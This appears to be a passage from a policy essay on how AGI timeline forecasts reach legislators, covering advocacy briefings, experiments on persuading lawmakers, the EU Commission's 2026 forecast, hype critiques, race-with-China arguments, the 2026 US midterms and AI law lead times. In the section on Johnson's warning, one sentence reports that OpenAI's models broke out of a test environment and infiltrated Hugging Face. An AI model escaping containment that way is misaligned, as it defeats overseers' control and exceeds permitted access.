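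Her advice on presentation also affects how much of a forecast reaches legislators. She tells advocates to avoid terms such as "AGI" or explain them in plain words, and to give parliamentarians points they can repeat to colleagues and constituents. "The people building it are frightened" is much easier to repeat than "a 25% chance by 2039, on a demanding definition". An honest and effective briefing may therefore leave a legislator much more worried about AI but with no timeline in mind.

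In her experience, a parliamentarian's party made less difference to a meeting than their personal background, such as having studied computer science, having worked on environmental problems that require international cooperation, or having a child in the technology industry. She also thinks sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of change have made the subject feel more immediate. Deepfakes are a real harm, but they have almost no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

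This is an advocate's own account. The parliamentarians were not chosen at random, and those who accepted an invitation were probably more curious about AI than those who ignored it. The 80–85% is García Martínez's impression, not the result of a questionnaire, and ControlAI has reason to describe its briefings as successful. She recognizes that parliamentarians are polite and will rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she gives more weight to actions. In the first period, about a third of those she met publicly backed the campaign's statement. That statement is about risk and regulation, so signing it doesn't show that a parliamentarian accepts any forecast of when superintelligence will come.

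### What experiments show about influencing legislators

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the curiosity of the people who choose to hear it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank in late 2021 to email the offices of all of the more than 7,300 American state legislators. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which combined three types of content with two ways of framing AI.

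Some emails contained a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others contained neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails described only the think tank. Within each type, half the versions stressed economic and geopolitical competition and the other half stressed ethical and social effects. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The outcome measure was engagement, defined as clicking on a link to further material, registering for the webinar or attending it.

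Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers conclude only that stories were as effective as expert information. The ethical framing worked as well as the economic one, and in a later summary Schiff and Schiff add that this held for both parties. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and among offices in states with less experience with AI policy. The offices most likely to need help were those new to AI, which were keen to learn, and those in small part-time legislatures, which responded less.

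The percentages are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If, for illustration, 5 in every 100 did, expert information would have raised the number to 6.4 and stories to 6.7. With equal groups of about 2,400 offices, each would have added roughly 35 to 40 offices. Engagement can therefore rise by a third while the great majority of offices still do not engage.

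The experiment also measured attention rather than belief. An aide may have clicked on the link, and a legislator may have read the fact sheet and rejected it. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT was released, when AI was less familiar to politicians, and the examples the researchers describe are about events and trends rather than predictions of AGI. The result gives some reason to think that a scenario told as a story, like AI 2027, can get as much attention from a legislator's office as a table of probabilities, but it doesn't show that a story makes a legislator expect AGI sooner.

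Experiments on other subjects suggest that who tells the story can matter. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes Penn State research in which policymakers engaged more with emails about research on substance use when the sender wrote about their own experience of substance use. A former AI employee who describes what they saw at work may benefit in the same way. But personal experience is better evidence about addiction, or about how a company treats safety, than about a technology that does not yet exist.

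Information can also change what legislators do. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest, in a southern state legislature. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes meeting about 75 legislators and preparing briefings on 16 real bills, four of which he picked at random for each legislator. This let him compare support for each bill between legislators who had been briefed on it and those who had not. Briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared an office with them. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), treats such cues from colleagues as one of three common sources of information, along with staff briefings and group discussion.

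Constituents can also have a large effect. In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan estimates that emails from constituents raised New Hampshire legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by 20 percentage points on critical votes. A legislator might respond to such emails because they contain new facts or because voters sent them, and only the first reason involves belief.

Some of this probably carries over to forecasts of AGI. A legislator who hears about a short timeline from a trusted colleague or a caucus's staff is more likely to act on it than one who receives a report from strangers, and one convinced member may influence the people nearby. Other parts may not carry over, because Zelizer's briefings dealt with bills that legislators could read and vote on within months, while a forecast of AGI concerns an event that may be decades away and that experts dispute. The experiments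 can show what gets an office's attention or persuades a legislator to sponsor a bill. But none of them asked legislators for a probability before and after they saw new evidence, so they can't show how far a legislator who expected AGI in 2050 would change that estimate after hearing a case for 2030.

### A forecast traced to its sources

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave one of the most prominent short timelines by a political leader. In a speech on the EU's budget on 20 May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. Because the Commission proposes EU laws, her beliefs can matter more for legislation than those of an ordinary member of parliament.

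In the text that the chamber of commerce EACCNY reproduced, she was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, not for a law on AI. The EU had allocated 90% of its money in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and less than 4% was flexible. She used AI as an example of how fast the world could change, and she did not need a date for that. Her case for flexibility would have been at least as strong if she had said that credible forecasts ranged from a year to several decades.

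The passage gave no source for either date, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning group, requested the documents behind it. The Commission answered about three months later. According to an Italian press report, L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three were heads of companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Altman. The fourth was Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal.

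On 10 November, 73 scientists from Europe and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, more than 200 had signed the letter. Its opening, which the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, names only the three executives and calls their claims marketing driven by profit and ideology. The signatories wanted the Commission to seek impartial scientific evidence and examine companies' claims more carefully. The letter also warned that relying on such claims could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate the companies that make them (Combs, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, 2025).

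If L'Indipendente is right about Bengio, the letter left out the one source who did not run a company. His inclusion makes the Commission's choice of sources look less careless, but it does not show that he expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. The letter also contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof". That standard is too high, because nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive, and the older date of 2050 would not meet it either.

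The scientists had a stronger case about the word "expect". Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Von der Leyen gave the same year and may well have taken it from Amodei, but she predicted what he had described only as an early possibility. In September 2024 Altman had spoken of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days is more than eight years, so that remark, at least, doesn't support a date of 2026.

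The Commission then changed its position without withdrawing the statement. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That claim was easier to defend, but it was not what the President had said. Her original statement is also hard to check, even now that the year has nearly passed, because she never said what "approaching" human reasoning would mean.

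It is also uncertain whether the speech was based on the four names. The Irish group complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply to its request contained a link with an address associated with ChatGPT. Such a link suggests that someone used the chatbot to find a source, though it does not prove that ChatGPT wrote the reply. This leaves open the possibility that officials looked for support only after the speech.

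### Whether imminence is a sales pitch

Critics see this case as part of a wider pattern. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that European governments have adopted the speculation of American executives as policy. They cite the Commission's expectation, in its "AI Continent" plan, that the next generation of models will bring a leap towards AGI, and a strategy under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make a strategic decision. The costs they list include a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity and about €7 million over three years for an in-house Commission chatbot.

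The quotation from the AI Continent plan shows that the idea of AGI has entered official documents. The spending is weaker evidence of a forecast's influence, because a government that thought AGI was a century away might still want a chatbot for its staff and more data centres for ordinary computing. Showing that a forecast caused the spending would require evidence that officials would have chosen differently if they had expected AGI later.

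Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory of why such forecasts persist. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. In "deep hype", companies promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can currently show that the promise is false, and attention and investment continue. Companies can call AGI imminent when they want money and light regulation, and distant or uncertain when someone asks for results. A vague definition of AGI makes this easier. According to press reports cited in the paper, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, which has no obvious connection with human-level ability.

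The theory identifies a real incentive, but the paper relies on a selection of public statements and contains no data on how legislators respond to them. To support its claim that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, it would need to compare forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. One of its examples fits the theory badly. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he kept that estimate until November 2026, when he raised the probability. As a co-founder he had a stake throughout, but he did not push the date back as it approached.

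Even if an executive has a motive to exaggerate, the claim may be true. The motive reduces how much a listener can learn from it. In odds, the rule is:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of hearing the claim if AGI is near ÷ chance of hearing it if AGI is not near)

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. An executive might say AGI is near with 90% probability if that were true and 80% if it were false, because the claim is profitable either way. Hearing the executive say it should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 22%. If a scientist with nothing to sell would say it with 60% probability when true and 20% when false, the estimate should rise from 20% to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why García Martínez answers the suspicion of hype by pointing to Hinton and Bengio instead of defending the executives. A second scientist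 who says the same thing should count for less than the first if both rely on the same evidence.

Warnings from people outside the companies weaken the critics' case, but by less than advocates sometimes suggest. They show that concern about advanced AI is more than a marketing campaign. However, most of them are about danger, and the critics' complaint is about dates. Forecasters who don't sell AI provide better evidence about dates. Most of the volunteers on Metaculus gain nothing if investors believe them, yet they expect AGI far sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, though their definition of AGI is easier to meet. Independent forecasters therefore don't agree that AGI is imminent, but a legislator can't dismiss every short timeline as a company's sales pitch.

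*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) relies on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect a new technique to produce AGI within five years. The result therefore doesn't support the article's title, though it is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that more computing power will certainly lead to AGI.

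The progress of 2026 has made it harder to defend the simplest version of the critics' argument, that talk of rapid progress is mostly salesmanship. If that were true, results should have fallen short of forecasts, but the errors Todd found were mostly forecasts that were too low. METR, which does not sell AI models, also estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Anthropic gave up some sales when it limited access to Mythos, though a sceptic could say that calling a model too dangerous for general release is a form of advertising. Hassabis's admission about his urgent language gives the critics some support.

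Critics can still reasonably reply that fast progress is not the same as the arrival of AGI. Salvaggio points out that without an agreed definition, almost any improvement can count as a step towards it. People who build AI also tend to have believed in advance that AGI was possible, because few others would choose the career. Those who leave and give up their shares show that they are sincere, but they may still hold their former colleagues' assumptions. Outside forecasters depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Critics can also point to Naam's data on real research tasks.

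Their reply is even stronger on policy. Even if AGI is near, it does not follow that governments should subsidise the companies that say so or leave them unregulated. Belsunces Gonçalves sees imminence as an argument for hands-off government, but ControlAI uses the prospect of superintelligence to argue for a ban, which is unlikely to serve the companies' interests.

The signatories' request for independent evidence is reasonable whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2050. A government could meet it by commissioning its own forecast and publishing it before a minister quotes it. The forecast would include a fixed definition of AGI, a probability for each year and a list of sources.

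## How voters, parties and rivalry with China shape the response

Even if legislators agreed on when AGI will arrive, they could still disagree about what to do, as respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey did. Bills in Congress differ just as widely. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a bill from Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. It also describes the FRONTIER Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, which would let developers continue development if they accept independent audits and report incidents.

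### Two arguments from one forecast

The argument for restraint has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. Such a capable system could do catastrophic harm if its developers lost control of it or if someone misused it.
3. Developers may not know how to prevent this by the time AGI arrives.
4. Companies will not slow down enough by themselves, because each fears that a rival will overtake it.
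5. A law could reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

If these are true, legislators should restrain developers soon. The argument for speed has the same first premise but reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive and lasting military and economic advantage.
3. China is close enough behind that a delay could cost the United States its lead.
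4. American rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones.
5. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of moving fast.

If these are true, legislators should avoid anything that slows American developers down.

A little algebra shows why a shorter timeline doesn't favour either side. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives soon. Suppose that, if it does, a restraining law would lower the chance of a catastrophe by *a* and raise the chance that China gets there first by *b*. If the harm from a catastrophe is *C* and the harm from a Chinese victory is *V*, the law does more good than harm when

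*p* × *a* × *C* > *p* × *b* × *V*

Since *p* appears on both sides, it cancels. A legislator who raises *p* from 10% to 50% should care five times as much about AI policy but has no reason to change position. That position should depend on how well the law would work, how much it would help China, and how bad each outcome would be. In an invented example, a law would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7% and raise the chance of a Chinese victory from 20% to 30%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a Chinese victory should support the law (0.03 × 5 is more than 0.10). Someone who thinks it would be only twice as bad should oppose it. The formula leaves out costs that arise whether or not AGI comes, such as paperwork, and the timeline does matter for those.

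### Johnson's warning about China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued for speed in AI development on 13 September 2026. He told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had called for a special session on AI. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just quit the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had urged AI companies to slow down.

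Johnson gave no date for AGI, and he said that legislators should handle AI as they had handled past technologies. That would be odd advice from someone who expected machines to match people at most intellectual work within three years. He may have thought that hasty rules are usually bad and that falling behind China is one of the harms they cause. His warning is therefore good evidence that the China argument is influential, but not that he expects AGI soon.

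One reply is that a country benefits from AGI only if it can control the technology. A system that American developers could not control would endanger Americans too, even if they built it six months before China did. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, told CNN that people must be able to turn off AI that goes rogue. If they can't, he said, they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse". The worry had some basis, since OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

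The argument for speed also rests on an assumption that makes losing control more likely. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if the first AGI quickly became much more capable, perhaps by doing its own AI research. Its developers would then have very little time to notice and correct a fault.

Supporters of the race can answer that American restraint would not remove the danger if China would build a dangerous system anyway, and that a lead buys time for safety testing. The second point works only if the leader is willing to slow down at some stage, so it does not justify going as fast as possible. The first is stronger, and it explains why people such as Lifland and colleagues, who want a slowdown, also want an international agreement. The argument against racing also does not address the fear that China might build an AGI and control it.

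How much regulation would slow American developers depends on the bill. A pause would delay them a lot, while a requirement to keep an off switch or report incidents would take them little time. A legislator who fears China could therefore consistently vote for a reporting rule and against a pause.

A government can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the year-end defence bill. This fits Johnson's warning about China. The Trump administration's policy is harder to reconcile with the idea of a race. By May 2026 its Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Officials who thought a Chinese victory would be a disaster would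 need a strong reason to approve those sales.

The China argument may not have won many votes either. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Politico after the November 2026 midterms that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She is only one observer, but she had no obvious reason to criticize her own party's message.

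### Why voters give little credit for preparation

Legislators who want to be re-elected also have to ask whether voters would reward them for acting. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a short timeline makes people more worried about their jobs or more eager for government action. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary of their paper in *The Journal of Politics*, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group saw no timeline.

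Respondents then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also rated several policies, including limits on automation and more money for AI research. When the researchers combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that worry about unemployment rose modestly but views on policy hardly changed. Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

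The university's summary is inconsistent about the effect of the date. Its opening says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but its account of the results says that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible, though they did not test this. The difference between the significant result for 2060 and the non-significant one for 2026 could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore seems to give no good evidence that an earlier date causes more alarm.

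The experiment has other limits. Respondents read one short text, whereas voters in 2026 had seen months of news about AI. The text was about jobs, and a forecast of catastrophe might have had a larger effect. The researchers also could not follow how views changed over time.

A study of disaster spending suggests that voters might not reward preparation even if they believed the forecast. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Relief is easy to see because it goes to people who know they need it. When preparation works, the damage never happens, and few voters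 give anyone credit for preventing it.

Together, the two studies suggest that a legislator would gain few votes by warning that AGI is near or by passing a law to prepare for it. Companies, however, would notice the law at once and could fund an opponent. The politically safer course is to wait for an accident and respond visibly. This is wasteful with floods, but people can rebuild afterwards. Waiting would be much worse with AGI if the first serious accident could not be reversed.

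But neither study shows that voters punish preparation. If most people have no firm view on rules for AGI, a legislator who believes the forecast has some freedom to act on it. Healy and Malhotra studied rewards to the president's party, but an individual member of Congress might be able to claim more personal credit, for example after a local incident. A sponsor can also combine preparation with something voters want now, such as protection from higher electricity bills.

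### What midterm voters objected to

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, and AI was a much larger issue than in any earlier American election. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters.

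The NBC and CBS results should probably not count as independent evidence. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that the polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, so the two networks may have drawn on the same interviews. Chance errors are small in a sample that large. The bigger problem is that the question covered "AI and data centers" together, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A voter angry about noise from a nearby building site and a voter afraid of superintelligence could both have called the issue crucial.

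Voters also often name several issues as major factors. In exit polls by CBS News (2026), majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, while 23% of all voters said the same of data centres. CBS News described the election as a referendum on President Trump, with most voters critical of his tariffs, his immigration policy and military action against Iran. The president's party also usually loses seats at midterms. Democrats might therefore have won comfortably without AI as an issue.

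Local ballots give clearer evidence about data centres. The Free Press Journal cites a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers give different totals, partly because some results came in late. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes. They were probably most common in places where people were already angry, so other American towns might vote differently, but voters in very different states clearly disliked the idea of a data centre nearby.

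Their reasons had little to do with AGI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports on their August poll of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Respondents explained their opposition in their own words:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
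|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Worse quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

At most, some of the 13% who distrusted AI were thinking of AGI. One wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which someone could also want for today's chatbots. The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But this was a single survey, so it can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already supported opposed them.

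Electricity bills had become an election issue a year earlier. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Georgia Power had raised its customers' bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, and that Democrats had just defeated two Republicans on the commission that regulates it. Analysts blamed higher bills on data centres, but also on bitcoin mining, grid modernisation and protection against extreme weather. Voters would have reason to be angry about such bills whenever they expected AGI to arrive.

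Fear of losing work is more closely related to AGI, but it doesn't depend on AGI either. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, the Swedish survey from 2024, 40.9% of respondents thought AI would lead to a major increase in unemployment, but only 28.4% thought it would ever do all types of jobs as well as people. Many therefore expect AI to cause mass unemployment without expecting AGI. Yet 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, more than expected AI to match people at every job. Some respondents evidently did not think of superintelligence as a step beyond AGI, so a poll that names both may not measure what forecasters mean by them. Swedish opinion may also differ from American opinion, and only a quarter of the people invited took part.

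General unease about AI was widespread by election day. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news report, says that two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. CBS News found that people with this view also tended to oppose data centres. A few successful candidates spoke directly about extreme risks. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, had called for a pause in AI development but campaigned mainly on local data centres. Neither win shows how many votes came from fear of AGI.

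This pattern is consistent with both Menon and Zhang, and Healy and Malhotra. Voters responded strongly to something they could see, hear or find on their electricity bills. A legislator can reasonably treat the result as a mandate to protect electricity customers, but would be guessing if they claimed that voters had also asked for a law on superintelligence.

### What the AI committees' money achieved

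Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter oversight. The nonprofit in its network, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a Public First nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used on elections, but Amodei himself gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

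NDTV Profit gives each network's overall spending and results. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) uses official filings up to 11 November, so its figures are not final.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, in NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Direct federal spending, in PaidForPolitics | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
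| Congressional candidates who won, in NDTV Profit | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The filings show money given to campaigns or spent directly for or against federal candidates, which partly explains why those totals are lower. They do not include money spent on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida. They also leave out transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to a group backing Scott Wiener, the author of several Californian AI laws. (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, mentions this transfer.)

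Many of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats, which makes its 41 wins less impressive. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to people who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how much this can matter, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which the AI committees modelled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

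The AI networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and advertising helps an unknown candidate most. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the best-known primary, for a House seat in Manhattan, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, although nobody can tell how he would have done without either network.

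In the last weeks of the campaign, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to save the seat of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She also lost. Miller and colleagues report that her opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, neither of which has much to do with AGI.

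These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy, because the advertisements seldom mentioned it. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies and another that repeated Trump's praise for a Republican in Utah. The committees were spending to win goodwill from future legislators, and perhaps to frighten those who might oppose them. The Bores race could have that effect on a legislator even if the advertising did not decide the outcome.

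Politicians backed by Leading the Future did not always side with its funders. Donalds ended up supporting state AI regulations that the funders opposed. Leading the Future also backed Obernolte in his June primary, and that month he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend an AI model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He and the network may still agree that the main rules should be federal. The two networks disagreed partly over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, so being "pro-industry" does not mean opposing every safety law.

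Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicts in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters more than pro-AI spending. This is plausible after an election in which heavy spending often failed, but Jacquez works for a progressive group and may be describing what he hopes will happen. AI regulation also needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman noted, so an industry that has lost most of the public could still block a bill by keeping 41 senators on its side.

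### How a president moves his party

Trump rejected the September 2026 warnings in a post, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president cannot order members of Congress to agree, but he can influence those in his own party in at least three ways.

Most legislators know little about AGI, and a Republican who has no position on an AI bill and twenty minutes to decide can save time by adopting the White House's. This may be one reason NOTUS found a wide gap between the parties on AI, even though the independent analyst's ratings showed none on AGI.

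Trump can also threaten Republican legislators' careers. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, whom Trump had targeted, came third in his Republican primary. The AI super PAC Leading the Future then backed Trump's choice for the seat, Julia Letlow. The report does not suggest that Trump opposed Cassidy because of AI, but other Republicans could see that defying Trump might put their seats at risk. The Innovation Council, a group led by the former Trump aide Taylor Budowich, makes the threat explicit on AI. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* (2026) reports that the group promised to support policymakers who stand with the president and to "hold accountable the ones who don't".

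Finally, the president can veto a bill. Members have less reason to take a risky vote for a law that he will probably reject, and party leaders have less reason to give it floor time. This is true even when the other party controls Congress.

Republicans facing a general election in 2026 had a reason not to follow Trump, because many of their own voters disliked data centres. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced a halt to new data centre permits. He made the change late and still lost to a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who said that the halt existed "in name only". His reversal shows that pressure from voters can outweigh a president's position, at least on local building projects.

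The effect on the next Congress is uncertain. Republicans may conclude that Trump's position on AI lost them seats. But many of those who kept their seats represent safe districts, where the primary is the main danger and the president's endorsement matters most. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules and protect electricity customers from costs created by data centres. Many senators from both parties must have voted for it, but because the bill also covers permits, the vote doesn't show that Republicans were breaking with Trump on AI.

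Chip exports are a better example of Republicans acting independently of Trump. He had let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, but in November Brian Mast, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records, and Johnson backed tighter limits. Many Republicans had strong views on China long before they had any on AI. Few legislators have equally firm views on when AGI will arrive, so a president's opinion is likely to carry more weight on that question. If Trump or a later president announced that AGI was two years away and called for strict rules, many Republicans who now oppose such rules might change their minds without having seen a new forecast.

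## Whether a law can take effect in time, and what acting early costs

Even if a president persuaded Congress that AGI was two years away, a law would have to bind developers before then to affect how they built it. Most recent AI laws have taken about two years or longer to become binding, although Congress has passed emergency laws on other subjects within days.

### How long recent laws took

| Law | Formal proposal | Signature or adoption | Start of duties or powers | Lead time |
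|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 4 years 3 months, or 5 years 3 months to fines |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed those duties | November 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
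| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | 24 January 2025, apparently as a bill on loans | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | At most 1 year 11 months, or 2 years 11 months to audits |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 23 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | Same day, for most powers | 3 days |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | 20 September 2008, as a Treasury draft | 3 October 2008 | Same day | 13 days |

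The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but its duties start in stages. A few bans took effect in February 2025. Makers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. National authorities also received enforcement powers that month. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that, in practice, these powers can be used only where governments have set up the authorities.

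The EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and credit, because the committee writing the technical standards needed more time. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the change was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. The EU took eight months to postpone duties it had spent more than five years preparing. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* stresses that the delay applies only to the high-risk rules. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for AGI, stayed in place.

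Sponsors introduced New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, on 5 March 2025 (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The legislature passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). She signed it on 19 December on the condition that legislators agree to amend it immediately, a method the New York Law Journal (2025) says she has used often.

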